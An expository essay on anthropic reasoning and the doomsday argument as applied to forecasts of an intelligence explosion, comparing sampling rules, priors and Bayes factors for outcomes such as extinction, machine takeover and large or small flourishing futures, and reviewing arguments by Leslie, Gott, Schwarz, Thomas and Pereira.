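# Anthropic reasoning and astronomically small probabilities in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

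## Intelligence explosions, their outcomes and anthropic reasoning

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that we exist, and from where and when we live. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence as AI systems improve their successors. Anthropic reasoning bears on forecasts of such an explosion because some of them end in a civilisation so large that people alive today would come extraordinarily early in its history.

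Suppose an intelligence explosion goes well and 10²⁰ minds, human or digital, eventually live. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people, or roughly 10¹¹, have lived so far. Everybody alive today would then fall within roughly the first billionth of all minds. The count of past births is rough, since no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past, but even if it were off by a factor of two, they would still fall within the first few billionths. The assumed 10²⁰ lies between Sandberg's estimates in *Observer selection effects* of roughly 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a billion years and more than 10²⁹ if it settles Earthlike planets across the Milky Way.

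Someone who thinks of herself as a random pick from all those minds will find it very surprising to be among the first billionth, but living now is much less surprising if history ends soon. People have used this difference to argue that catastrophe is near, that superintelligence will never exist, that our time is less decisive than it looks, or that we live in a simulation.

### The explosion and four ways it could end

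The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good (1966) welcomed the prospect, and opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

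Researchers disagree about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the most common models use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold shortly before month eighteen. Thorstad doubts that such growth could last long, partly because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Most anthropic arguments assume that an explosion occurs and concern what happens afterward.

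As Thorstad describes the literature, machines could copy living humans into digital form, which is the hopeful outcome, or they could leave humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant. Anthropic reasoning depends on the number of minds, so sorting outcomes into good and bad is too coarse for it. Four cases cover most of the possibilities, and their population figures are illustrative.

| Outcome | What becomes of humanity | Minds still to come |
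|---|---|---|
| Extinction | It dies out and no other minds succeed it | close to none |
| Machine takeover | It dies out or permanently loses control, and the machines multiply | 10²⁰ or more |
| Large flourishing future | Civilisation survives, goes well and grows enormously | 10²⁰ or more |
| Small flourishing future | Civilisation survives and goes well at about its present size | about 10¹² |

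The last figure assumes ten billion people at a time, each living eighty years, for ten thousand years. Extinction and machine takeover are at opposite ends of the population column, although both are catastrophes in the sense that matters to most people, because humanity dies out or loses its future for good.

### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes factors

Every argument of this family works by updating odds, and a village raffle shows how. A friend draws ticket number 7 from a drum. You do not know whether the drum held 10 tickets or 1,000, but going by earlier years, you think 1,000 is nine times as probable. That is your prior probability, the one you assign before taking the ticket number into account. Expressed as odds, it is 9 to 1 in favour of 1,000 tickets.

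The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The chance of drawing number 7 is 1 in 10 if the drum holds 10 tickets and 1 in 1,000 if it holds 1,000. The ratio of these two likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is 100 in favour of the small raffle. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 100 to 9, or about a 92% probability that the drum holds 10 tickets.

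Suppose instead that the organisers hand out tickets in order and your friend was seventh in the queue. She still has number 7, but she would have received it whether the roll held 10 tickets or 1,000. The likelihood is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is 1, and your odds return to 9 to 1 for the big raffle.

A person's birth rank is his or her place in the order of all human births, which is about a hundred billion for people alive now. Unlike the number on the ticket, it was not drawn at random, so getting a Bayes factor from it requires a reason to treat it as if it had been. Most of the philosophical trouble starts with finding that reason. Bostrom says explicitly in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002) that the arithmetic is easier than defending the conditional probabilities that go into it.

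### Two sampling rules and the reference class

The best-known rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom develops in his book *Anthropic Bias*. Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers, past, present and future, in a set called your reference class. A refined version draws moments of observation instead of whole observers.

Its main rival is the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all *possible* observers. As Sandberg points out, the draw is weighted by each observer's probability of existing, so a possible person in a far-fetched world counts for little. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, and a world with twice as many gets twice the weight. This extra weight offsets the evidence that an early birth rank provides for futures with few observers,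 which is why Olum (2000) adopted SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

*What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, an introduction to the subject for general readers, separates the two with a toy case. The universe consists of two rooms. Each room holds either a girl or a boy, determined by a separate flip of a fair coin. You wake up knowing all this and notice that you are a girl. What is the probability that the other room also holds a girl?

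Under SSA, the probability that both occupants are girls, given that you are one, is one half. Of the four equally probable arrangements, one has two girls, two have one girl and one boy, and one has two boys. A randomly chosen occupant is a girl with probability one in the first case, one half in the mixed cases, and zero in the last. Your being a girl therefore makes the two mixed arrangements together as probable as the arrangement with two girls. If the boys are replaced by rocks, which are not observers, a randomly chosen observer is a girl in any world that has observers. Your evidence then fits three arrangements equally well, and the SSA answer drops to one third. Under SIA it stays at one half, because the world with two girls has two observers and so gets twice the weight of a world with one.

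The possibility that the other room holds a chimpanzee makes no difference under SIA. Under SSA, the answer is one half if chimpanzees belong in the reference class and one third if they do not, but SSA does not specify whether they belong.

Bostrom argues that the reference class cannot be so wide that it includes rocks, or so narrow that it excludes everyone born before you. If the class contained only people born on or after the day you were born, you would be one of its first members and would have to conclude that the end was close. Anyone who did the same with another date would have to conclude this too. Many possible classes remain between those limits. The philosopher John Leslie thought this harmless, because you can choose the class that suits your question, even one that includes descendants with godlike intelligence, and adjust the priors to match.

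Bostrom's reply seems right. Suppose the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA would die out at the same moment as humanity. We can then calculate the probability that humanity dies out before 2100 using either all humans or only those people as the reference class. The two calculations give different answers even though the hypothesis and its prior are the same, so no adjustment to that single prior can reconcile them.

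The choice of reference class matters a great deal in reasoning about an intelligence explosion, since nearly all of the 10²⁰ minds in the opening illustration would be digital. If our class includes them, we are among its first billionth, but if it excludes them, we may be quite ordinary members of a class that stops growing when machines take over most of the thinking.

### How the argument developed

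The anthropic arguments about superintelligence all derive from the doomsday argument, the inference from our early birth rank that fewer people will ever live than we would otherwise expect. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it around 1980, according to Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996). Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) describe Carter's lectures on it as largely unpublished, and later authors usually cite a 1983 text. The physicist H. B. Nielsen seems to have had a similar idea by 1981.

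Leslie heard of Carter's idea secondhand and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. He put it in Bayesian form, with a prior based on ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and dangerous technology. He insisted that it only shifts the odds, so someone who starts out very confident in a long future may still be fairly confident afterwards. He wanted readers to be more cautious about such dangers, not to despair.

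J. Richard Gott III published his own version of the doomsday argument in *Nature* in 1993. His rule is that if nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, you can expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it fell twenty years later, within the rule's 50% range. Applying the rule to humanity, with births in place of years, he put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about 10⁻⁹.

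Bostrom rejects this version because it uses no prior probability. For example, a terrorist with a truck full of explosives who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to forecast its future from its age. Bostrom thinks Leslie's version is much better, though he believes it also fails. He adds that even a sound doomsday argument would not necessarily imply doom. The population might shrink and last for a very long time, or people might become "posthumans" who fall outside the reference class.

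Leslie wrote in 1996 that human thought was unlikely to be transferred in the next few centuries to machines that people would want to call human, so the doomsday warning could stand without settling whether such machines count. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If digital minds are observers like us, and an intelligence explosion would produce vast numbers of them, then under SSA the fact that we are human and living this early is evidence against such a future.

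### Three small numbers

Discussions of these arguments are full of figures like "one in a billion", and the figure can stand for quite different things.

One such small probability is the likelihood of our position given a large future. With 10¹¹ people so far and 10²⁰ minds in all, the chance that a random draw lands as early as we do is 10⁻⁹. This is the probability of the evidence if the large future is real, not the probability that the future will be large, and it doesn't refute a large future on its own. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but getting that order is no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled. A tiny likelihood counts against a hypothesis only when a rival with a reasonable prior probability makes the same evidence much more probable. Gott's 10⁻⁹ for colonising the galaxy is in effect a likelihood of this sort, which he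 treats as the probability of the hypothesis itself.

Another small probability is the prior probability of living at a decisive time. Suppose that 10²⁰ minds will live and that a single generation determines how things go for the rest. About eight billion people are alive now, so if the decisive generation is that size, the chance that a randomly chosen mind belongs to it is a little under one in ten billion. This is the probability that our generation is the decisive one before considering any evidence, and evidence can raise it.

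In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen presents an anthropic argument based on our ability to affect the long run, and holds that it is valid even if one rejects the doomsday argument. He also considers avoiding his argument's gloomy implications by becoming much less confident that we have that ability.

The chance that a particular action averts a disaster is a different kind of probability. Suppose a research project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. That figure depends on the state of the technology, the people working on it and what would have happened without them. One could estimate it without any view about reference classes, and nobody uses Bayes' theorem to update it on the fact of being born early. People use it to make decisions by multiplying it by what is at stake. If 10²⁰ lives are at stake, the product is 10¹³ lives. Some readers will distrust that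 product, but their objection is to a way of making choices under uncertainty and doesn't depend on anthropic reasoning.

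## How a large future becomes a tiny probability

Suppose an intelligence explosion is coming and can end in only two ways. In the first, a catastrophe wipes out humanity after a total of 2 × 10¹¹ births, about twice the number so far. In the second, humanity flourishes and 10²⁰ people eventually live, including digital minds. You have studied the technology and the companies building it, and you are 99% confident that humanity will flourish. These figures are illustrative.

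### Two outcomes and one birth rank

Under SSA, if N people ever live, you have a 1/N probability of holding any given birth rank from 1 to N. Your rank is about 10¹¹, and someone holds that rank in both futures, so the relative probability of each future is its prior probability multiplied by its own 1/N.

| | Catastrophe | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Total births | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10²⁰ |
| Prior probability | 1% | 99% |
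| Likelihood of your exact rank | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Prior times likelihood | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Posterior probability | 99.99998% | 0.00002% |

The Bayes factor is 5 × 10⁻¹² divided by 10⁻²⁰, or 5 × 10⁸ in favour of catastrophe. Odds of 99 to 1 for flourishing become 99 to 500 million, so the probability of flourishing falls from 99% to about one in five million. The two outcomes would end up equally likely only if the prior probability of catastrophe were about two in a billion.

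For any two futures that both reach your rank, the Bayes factor is the larger total divided by the smaller one. Your rank rules out futures that end before reaching it but doesn't otherwise affect the result, so the factor is the same whether you are the 60-billionth person or the 190-billionth. Olum does the same calculation with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion. The factor is then only 1,000, so someone who started with a one-in-a-thousand probability of the short future would end up at about even odds.

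As with the shuffled pack of cards, we can't conclude anything from the figure of 10⁻²⁰ alone, because the likelihood of your exact rank is also tiny under catastrophe, at one in 200 billion.

The evidence can be described more coarsely, as the fact that you are among the first 10¹¹ people rather than your exact rank. The likelihood of that is one half under catastrophe and 10⁻⁹ under flourishing. Both likelihoods are 10¹¹ times larger than those for your exact rank, so their ratio is still 5 × 10⁸. Since the likelihood under flourishing can be 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁹ depending on how much detail the description includes, neither number measures the strength of the evidence.

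The strength of the update depends on the rival hypothesis. If the only alternative to a future of 10²⁰ people were one of 10¹⁹, your exact rank would still have a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ under the larger future. But the Bayes factor favoring the smaller future would be only 10, so your 99% credence in the larger one would fall to about 91%.

In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that two hypotheses are far too few. He starts with a uniform prior over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After he takes birth rank into account, the probability of each total N above our rank is proportional to 1/N. A total of exactly 10¹¹ is then a thousand times as probable as a total of exactly 10¹⁴, but only about as probable as the thousand totals just above 10¹⁴ combined. Every factor of ten above our rank gets the same share of the probability. There are 89 such factors between 10¹¹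 and 10¹⁰⁰, so the chance that the total stays below 2 × 10¹¹ is about 0.3%.

That forecast is hardly alarming, because Schwarz's prior put nearly all its probability on enormous totals. But the prior gave such a small total a probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁹, and updating on birth rank raised it by more than 86 orders of magnitude. Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* rejects the objection that a larger hypothesis space makes the doomsday argument's effect go away, and on this evidence he is right.

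### Drawing a ball from an urn

Defenders of the argument usually explain it with an urn. The urn holds either 2 × 10¹¹ numbered balls or 10²⁰, and you are 99% sure that it holds 10²⁰. If you draw a ball at random and its number is about 10¹¹, you should be almost certain that the urn holds only 2 × 10¹¹. Defenders then ask you to think of your own birth as the draw.

One difficulty is that no physical process assigned you at random to a place in the sequence of births. *Against Self-Location* (2024) raises this objection to the argument that we live in a simulation, and treats the doomsday argument as the same type of reasoning. It holds that you may spread your confidence evenly over the possible positions, but that rationality doesn't require you to, so the argument establishes little.

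In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) reply with the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. You can reasonably give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone placed the prize at random, as long as you have no reason to favour one door over another.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now*, adds that we treat ourselves as random picks all the time. He doesn't know his blood type, but he puts the chance that it is AB negative below 1%, because fewer than 1% of people have it. In a closer parallel, he imagines ranking everyone by the latitude of their birthplace, starting at the South Pole. He was born at about 56° north. If he knew nothing about what lay further north, the number of people born south of him would be a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him. Giving people unequal weights,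 he argues, would favour some groups over others for no reason, and the weights would change whenever countries split or merged.

The defenders seem to have the stronger argument for a single future of known size. If you knew that exactly N people would ever live and nothing about your place among them, it would be odd to favour any particular rank. But the doomsday calculation compares futures of different sizes, and the analogy is weaker for that comparison.

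You were certain to draw a ball whichever urn you reached into. Olum asks whether our existence was certain in the same way. He imagines a large pool of experimental subjects, each in a separate waiting room. The experimenter tosses a fair coin and moves ten subjects to numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she chooses subjects at random, being chosen is evidence for tails by a factor of 100, and learning that your room is one of the first ten brings you back to even odds. If she had instead decided beforehand to include you whatever the result, being chosen is not evidence for either result, and learning that your room is one of the first ten leaves you 99% confident of heads.

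The doomsday calculation depends on the version with the guaranteed place. Olum thinks our situation is like the random version, because otherwise each of us would have to suppose that our own existence was certain while most other people's was not. SIA builds this view into the sampling rule, which exactly cancels the Bayes factor.

Another difference is that you don't know the number on the ball until you draw it, whereas you have known roughly when you live for as long as you can remember. According to *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, the physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar point in his review of Leslie's book. This difference is less serious, because a detective who has known about a fingerprint for weeks can still sensibly ask how probable it would be if the butler were guilty.

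### Gott's interval and its prior

The two-outcome calculation follows Leslie's version, which only shifts a prior probability. Someone who initially gave catastrophe a one-in-a-trillion probability would raise it to about one in 2,000. Dieks (2007) stresses that the actual values can only be based on experience.

Gott's version uses no prior and gives a range of dates. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its life. There is a 95% chance that this moment falls within the middle 95% of that life. At the start of that stretch, one fortieth of the life has passed and 39 times as much remains. At the end, only one fortieth remains. Gott therefore concludes with 95% confidence that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Olum reports that Gott took our species to be about 200,000 years old and predicted that it would last between 5,100 years and 7.8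 million years more.

There have been 10¹¹ births so far, so the same rule predicts between about 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion more. A flourishing future of 10²⁰ people is far above that range. The rule can be applied to anything with an age or a count. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025) playfully applies it to mentions of the doomsday argument on the online forum LessWrong. There had been 44, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 1,716 more.

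The problem is in the last step. Whatever a thing's lifespan, 95% of its moments lie in the middle 95%. But once you know the age is 200,000 years, the probability that the lifespan falls in the stated range depends on how common different lifespans were to begin with, so it need not be 95%. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that probability theory doesn't justify this step, because the total duration is unknown and needs its own prior distribution.

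Gott later endorsed a Bayesian version with a prior proportional to 1/T or, for births, to 1/N. According to *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), this choice is fairly standard in statistics, though contentious. The prior gives every factor of ten the same probability, so a total between 10¹¹ and 10¹² starts out as probable as one between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of 1/N gives a posterior proportional to 1/N². The chance that the total is at least Y times our present rank is then 1/Y. For 10²⁰ births and a rank of 10¹¹, that is 10⁻⁹, which is about the probability Gott gave to our colonising the galaxy. A forecaster who was 99% confident of flourishing would not accept the 1/N prior.

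In *Doomsday*, Lampton (2019) criticizes a similar inference from confidence intervals, which holds that if N people ever live, only 1% of them have ranks below 0.01N, so we should be 99% confident that N is less than 10¹³. Lampton attributes this result to frequentist probability or faulty Bayesian inference, and concludes that the doomsday argument has no predictive power. The criticism works against an interval with no stated prior, but the two-outcome derivation states its prior and applies Bayes' theorem correctly, so a critic has to dispute its likelihoods or its prior.

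### What else we know

Schwarz's other complaint is that we know a great deal besides our birth rank. His example is a colony of bacteria that has doubled every hour for days and now numbers 100 million. If you had to guess how many bacteria will ever live in it, you would expect the growth to continue for a while. By the same reasoning, the growth of the human population is evidence for a larger future population. We also have reasons to think this growth will slow down, and Schwarz finds it very hard to say how to weigh all the evidence together. A commenter on his post compared the usual argument to concluding that Tweety can probably fly because Tweety is a bird, when you know Tweety is a penguin. Schwarz agreed that this was his main point.

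In Leslie's version, such knowledge belongs in the prior. The 99% in the example was supposed to reflect everything you know about the technology and its makers, so a defender can accept all of Schwarz's evidence and still multiply by the Bayes factor. It is harder to say whether that factor still holds once the rest of the evidence is included.

Brewer and colleagues argue that it does. They describe a reasoner named Alice in complete detail, including her middle name, childhood pet and birth rank k. Let ε be the tiny probability that whoever is born k-th has all of Alice's other traits. If N is at least k, the probability that Alice exists is ε. The probability that she is then selected from the N people is 1/N, so the full likelihood is ε/N. The extra detail makes the likelihood far smaller, but by the same factor for both futures, so ε cancels in the ratio and the factor of 5 × 10⁸ remains.

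Neal, whose 2006 method they adapt, leaves out the step in which Alice is selected. His evidence is that somebody with exactly these memories exists. The likelihood is then ε for both futures, so the Bayes factor is 1, and birth rank only rules out totals smaller than itself. The disagreement is about whether "I am Alice" is evidence beyond "Alice exists", so more facts about Alice cannot settle it.

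Brewer and colleagues accept that their answer has an awkward consequence for someone who knows she is the only survivor of a calamity. Counting backwards from the end, she is number 1, so by the same reasoning she should lower her confidence that many people lived before her. They reply that she would know far more about the past than we know about the future, and that strong prior knowledge can withstand what they call a relatively modest factor of 1/N. The factor is modest when the totals being compared are close together, but between 2 × 10¹¹ and 10²⁰ it is 500 million.

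Schwarz doesn't think total evidence solves the puzzle. He offers a cleaner version, Doom II, in which we have built a device that will either destroy all humans or ensure that we survive among the planets for millions of years. It will destroy us if a certain digit of a physical constant is even and save us if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit, and population growth has no bearing on it, so a probability of one half for each outcome seems reasonable. Yet the birth-rank calculation implies that the digit is almost certainly even, which Schwarz finds unreasonable.

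### When the chances are known

Olum describes a gambler who is about to throw dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies. If she wins, vastly more people will live, and she will turn out to have been one of the earliest. Under the doomsday calculation, she should expect to lose even though the dice are fair.

He also imagines a nearby star with a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Suppose we commit to colonising space if it explodes, and not otherwise. The calculation then gives the explosion a low probability, even if the star has already exploded and the effects have yet to reach us. Bostrom (2000) found consequences of SSA that he considered more counterintuitive than the doomsday argument, and used them to develop a revised rule that avoids the argument.

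In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2021) develops the unease about the dice into a general objection. He starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that your confidence in an outcome should normally match its known chance. If you know a coin is fair, you should give heads a probability of one half. The usual exception is evidence that bears on the result itself, such as seeing how the coin landed. A defender of the doomsday argument has to treat birth rank as evidence of that kind.

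In Thomas's example, there is a one-half chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people, and a one-half chance that 100 quadrillion people live. You learn that you are the 70-billionth. The doomsday calculation shifts the odds toward early extinction by a factor of a million. Thomas says your probability of early extinction should still be one half.

The doomsday calculation applies known chances to somebody who has no idea who or when she is, and then updates on her birth rank. But people who use the chances of a coin toss already know who they are and roughly when they live, so a principle that applied only to people completely ignorant of their own position would be useless in ordinary life. Thomas therefore holds that a person's confidence should match the known chances if her evidence gives her exactly one position in each world it leaves open. Somebody who knows that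 she is the 70-billionth person meets that condition.

To give the long future a probability of one half after learning your rank, you must have started with a strange opinion, favouring it by a million to one. In the 99% example, if that figure were a known chance, you would have had to start with odds of about 50 billion to one in favour of flourishing. Thomas grants that such confidence is ridiculous, but so is the position of a person who knows nothing about who or when she is, and we have little reason to trust our intuitions about that position.

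Thomas supports his principle with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and somebody tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with her memory of Monday erased. On Sunday she should give heads a probability of one half. When she wakes on Monday and learns what day it is, she again knows exactly where she is in time, so Thomas's principle again gives one half. Working back from this, he argues that she should give heads one third before she learns the day. Some philosophers say one half at that point. If they update in the normal way, they must then move to two thirds on learning that it is Monday, which parallels the doomsday shift. Dieks also connects the two problems. He argues that people who answer one third should reject the doomsday argument and that people who answer one half should accept it, but he thinks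 one half is the wrong answer.

The principle has limited direct use for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because these are not known chances like those of a fair coin. For such cases, Thomas suggests asking what "probable" originally meant. The doomsday argument works if the prior describes what somebody should believe in complete ignorance of her own position, but fails if the prior already takes her position for granted.

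This is a serious problem for the calculation at the start of this section. A forecaster who is 99% confident of flourishing has usually reached that figure by studying the laboratories, machines and governments of her own time, knowing what year it is. If she then multiplies her odds by one in 500 million, she treats the figure as if she had formed it without any of this knowledge. A defender of the calculation could ask her to estimate what she would have believed without knowing her place in history, but few people have a stable opinion about that.

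Thomas leaves a difficulty in his own theory unsolved. The universe may be large enough to contain near-perfect copies of us and our surroundings. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people in the long future are a million widely separated copies of the same 100 billion. Even if you know everything about yourself, you cannot tell which of a million identical people you are, so the principle no longer applies directly. A generalisation of the principle implies that you should be extremely confident in the future with more copies, whatever the known chances. Thomas accepts this result, though he calls it the part of his view he finds least satisfying.

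### Doom, Stars and a numbered ticket

A LessWrong post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, is more sceptical of the whole exercise. Its main suggestion, made half in jest, is that people who wonder why they live so early are probably concentrated in the period soon after the rise of science, before anyone has better answers. If so, we should expect someone who asks the question to live early. In the two-outcome calculation, the number of people who ask might then be about the same in both futures, which would make the Bayes factor close to 1. This answer works only if the people who ask are the right reference class.

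The post also says the doomsday argument mixes frequentist and Bayesian reasoning. Nobody can randomly sample all the humans who will ever live until humanity is extinct, so according to the post, a prior that assumes such a sample requires knowledge of the future and violates causality. The criticism about mixing fits Gott's interval quite well, but the two-outcome calculation doesn't require anyone to take the sample. It requires only a statement of what you would expect *if* the total were N. You can say what you would expect to draw from an urn if it held N balls without knowing how many it holds.

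In the discussion below the post, the writer argues that the probability of our position must be calculated separately under each hypothesis, "Doom" and "Stars", and that neither result can change the odds between them because each assumes its own hypothesis. The second claim is wrong, since every Bayesian update compares probabilities calculated this way. In the raffle, each chance of drawing number 7 also assumed a particular drum size, and their ratio still multiplied the odds of the small raffle by 100.

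Another participant makes a better objection, arguing that if a certain person exists on both hypotheses, and one hypothesis merely adds a great many other people, then being that person is no reason to favour the smaller population. On this view, the likelihood is the same on both hypotheses, so the odds don't change. This is an informal version of Neal's position, which accepts Bayes' theorem but disputes the likelihoods.

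A commenter then gives the example of a shop in which each customer takes a numbered ticket, starting from 1. You know the shop has been open for a couple of hours, but you have no idea when it will close. Your ticket is number 20, and customers are arriving faster and faster. It seems absurd to conclude that the shop will close soon just because your number would otherwise be unusually low.

Somebody else replies with an imaginary place called Glimmer. Half of its shops open from nine to five, and the other half stay open day and night until they go out of business. Ticket numbers restart only when a shop closes. You walk into a random shop and get ticket number 20. This time the ticket is good evidence that you are in a nine-to-five shop, because the numbers in the other shops reach the tens of thousands.

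The two cases differ in the same way as the raffle drum and the queue. In Glimmer, you could have been any customer in a shop's sequence, whereas in the original shop you would have received roughly the same ticket whatever the closing time. The doomsday calculation treats us like the customer in Glimmer, as if each of us could have been born at any point in human history, including a future that may never happen.

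## Which outcomes the calculation can tell apart

The doomsday calculation distinguishes possible futures only by how many observers they contain. Once a mind is in the reference class, it makes no difference whether it is human or whether its life goes well. The calculation therefore can't reliably separate catastrophes from flourishing futures, since either can contain many observers or few.

### Four outcomes counted two ways

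Suppose a forecaster thinks an intelligence explosion is as likely to end in catastrophe as in flourishing. She expects a catastrophe would almost always leave machines in charge, so she gives machine takeover 49% and extinction without successors 1%. She gives a large flourishing future and a small one 25% each.

The totals are again illustrative. If humanity goes extinct or machines take over, 2 × 10¹¹ people will have lived, and a takeover adds 10²⁰ machine minds. Both flourishing futures add another 10¹² biological people, and the large one also adds about 10²⁰ digital minds. A future's penalty is its total number of observers divided by 2 × 10¹¹, and its odds relative to extinction fall by that factor.

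| Outcome | Prior | Penalty, machines counted | Posterior | Penalty, machines not counted | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 1 | 18% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Machine takeover | 49% | 500 million | 1 in 57 million | 1 | 83% |
| Large flourishing future | 25% | 500 million | 1 in 111 million | 5.5 | 7.7% |
| Small flourishing future | 25% | 5.5 | 82% | 5.5 | 7.7% |

If machines count, the doomsday argument lowers the forecaster's probability of catastrophe from 50% to 18%. It penalizes the takeover she feared most as heavily as the large flourishing future, and most of the probability moves to the small flourishing one. If machines don't count, the same birth rank and priors raise her probability of catastrophe to 85%, nearly all of it from takeover.

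An essay on typicality in the online magazine Edge comes close to the first version. Its author assumes that we are typical among intelligent objects, "human or artificial", and infers that humans are extremely unlikely to continue for many millions of years or to be replaced by a much larger or longer-lived civilisation, such as one of thinking machines. The author expects our demise within a million years, but adds that we can't infer from typicality whether artificial intelligence will cause it.

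The essay treats being early in time and being early in the count of observers as the same kind of surprise, but we can be much earlier by one measure than by the other. If the population averaged ten billion for another million years and people lived eighty years each, there would be about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ more births, and we would be among the first 0.1% of people. Measured in years, we would be about a sixth of the way through our species' history, which is hardly surprising. A flourishing future of moderate size can therefore look very improbable or quite ordinary, depending on whether we count people or years.

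### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses typicality to argue that we will probably not build superintelligent machines. He begins with an example in which 95% of people have one variant of a gene that slightly affects colour vision, and 5% have the other. If you know which variant you have but not which is common, you should be 95% confident that yours is the common one, so your own case is evidence about everybody else.

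He then applies this reasoning to all conscious beings, but humans are a tiny fraction of the conscious animals on Earth, even if only mammals are conscious. If each conscious being counts once, we are already very unusual. Sampling moments of experience instead of whole lives doesn't solve this problem, because animals have a great many moments too.

To solve this, Pereira weights each moment by the size of the mind that has it, an approach he calls the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. He compares it to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. As an invented example, suppose eight billion people share the planet with a trillion other conscious animals. People are 0.8% of the total by number, but if each animal's mind is a thousandth the size of a person's, people account for 89% of the consciousness. Pereira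 grants that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to make up for their small number. He suggests that a measure such as Φ, from the integrated information theory of consciousness, might eventually settle the question.

The rest of Pereira's argument has three premises. If we create one superintelligent AI, many will follow. If many exist, they will dominate the total amount of consciousness across space and time. Human minds should be fairly typical of that total, so superintelligent AIs probably do not dominate it. He concludes that we will probably not create a superintelligent AI. By "superintelligent" he means a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If each such mind were a thousand times the size of a person's, eight million of them would have as much consciousness as everyone alive today.

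Without the weighting, a single enormous machine would count as one observer and would hardly affect how typical we are. Pereira points out that under his weighting rule, it could dominate the total on its own.

Counting animals also weakens the evidence against a machine takeover. Suppose 10¹⁸ conscious animals live at some time whether or not machines take over, and each counts as much as a person. Adding 10²⁰ machines then makes the total about 100 times larger, so the penalty for takeover is about 100 instead of 500 million. A reasoner who already accepts that she is a rare human among so many animals has less reason to be surprised that she is not a machine.

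The weighting is also the weakest part of the argument. Pereira adopts it because humans would be atypical without it, then uses the typicality of humans as evidence about the future. Someone who accepts that humans are atypical among animals could just as well accept that they are atypical among minds in general.

Pereira considers whether the premises could fail because there are only a few superintelligent machines, or because future computers are used for other things, such as simulating less powerful minds. He finds neither likely enough to make a future full of superintelligence plausible. He also thinks the argument makes human-level AI less likely. If you learn that a road is under 100 miles long, you should become less confident that it is at least 10 miles long. Similarly, learning that progress stops short of superintelligence makes it more likely that it stops short of human-level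 AI too.

His conclusion is more modest than his title. He says the argument doesn't identify the obstacle to superintelligence, which might be that we destroy ourselves or that the machines are much harder to build than people imagine. The conclusion also concerns civilisations across the whole universe, so superintelligence could be rare in general and still appear on Earth.

### Whether the machines are conscious

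Pereira's second premise fails if superintelligent machines have no experiences. He discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese replies by following written instructions. Searle infers that a digital computer, which also manipulates symbols by rule, understands nothing. Pereira answers that individual neurons understand nothing either, yet together they form a conscious brain. He adds that Searle regards the brain as a machine, so even if Searle is right about digital computers, people might build a conscious machine that works more like a brain.

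*The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a short LessWrong post, bases a prediction on this possibility. If conscious machines of human origin will fill the future, any given observer should expect to be one of them. We are not, so perhaps the machines that fill the future will not be conscious. Its author puts little weight on the argument and is more inclined to think such reasoning is a poor way to predict a civilisation's future from inside it.

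A commenter on the post makes the inference precise with two equally likely universes. In both, 10¹¹ humans live and then build an AI that kills them. In one universe the AI spreads as 10⁵⁰ conscious machines, and in the other the machines are not conscious. Under SSA, a human should be almost certain that she is in the second universe, with odds of 10³⁹ to 1. The commenter finds this wildly overconfident, because if both universes existed, half the humans would be wrong. Someone else accepts the arithmetic but replies that the machines' mistakes should be counted too, in which case only one observer in 10³⁹ would be wrong.

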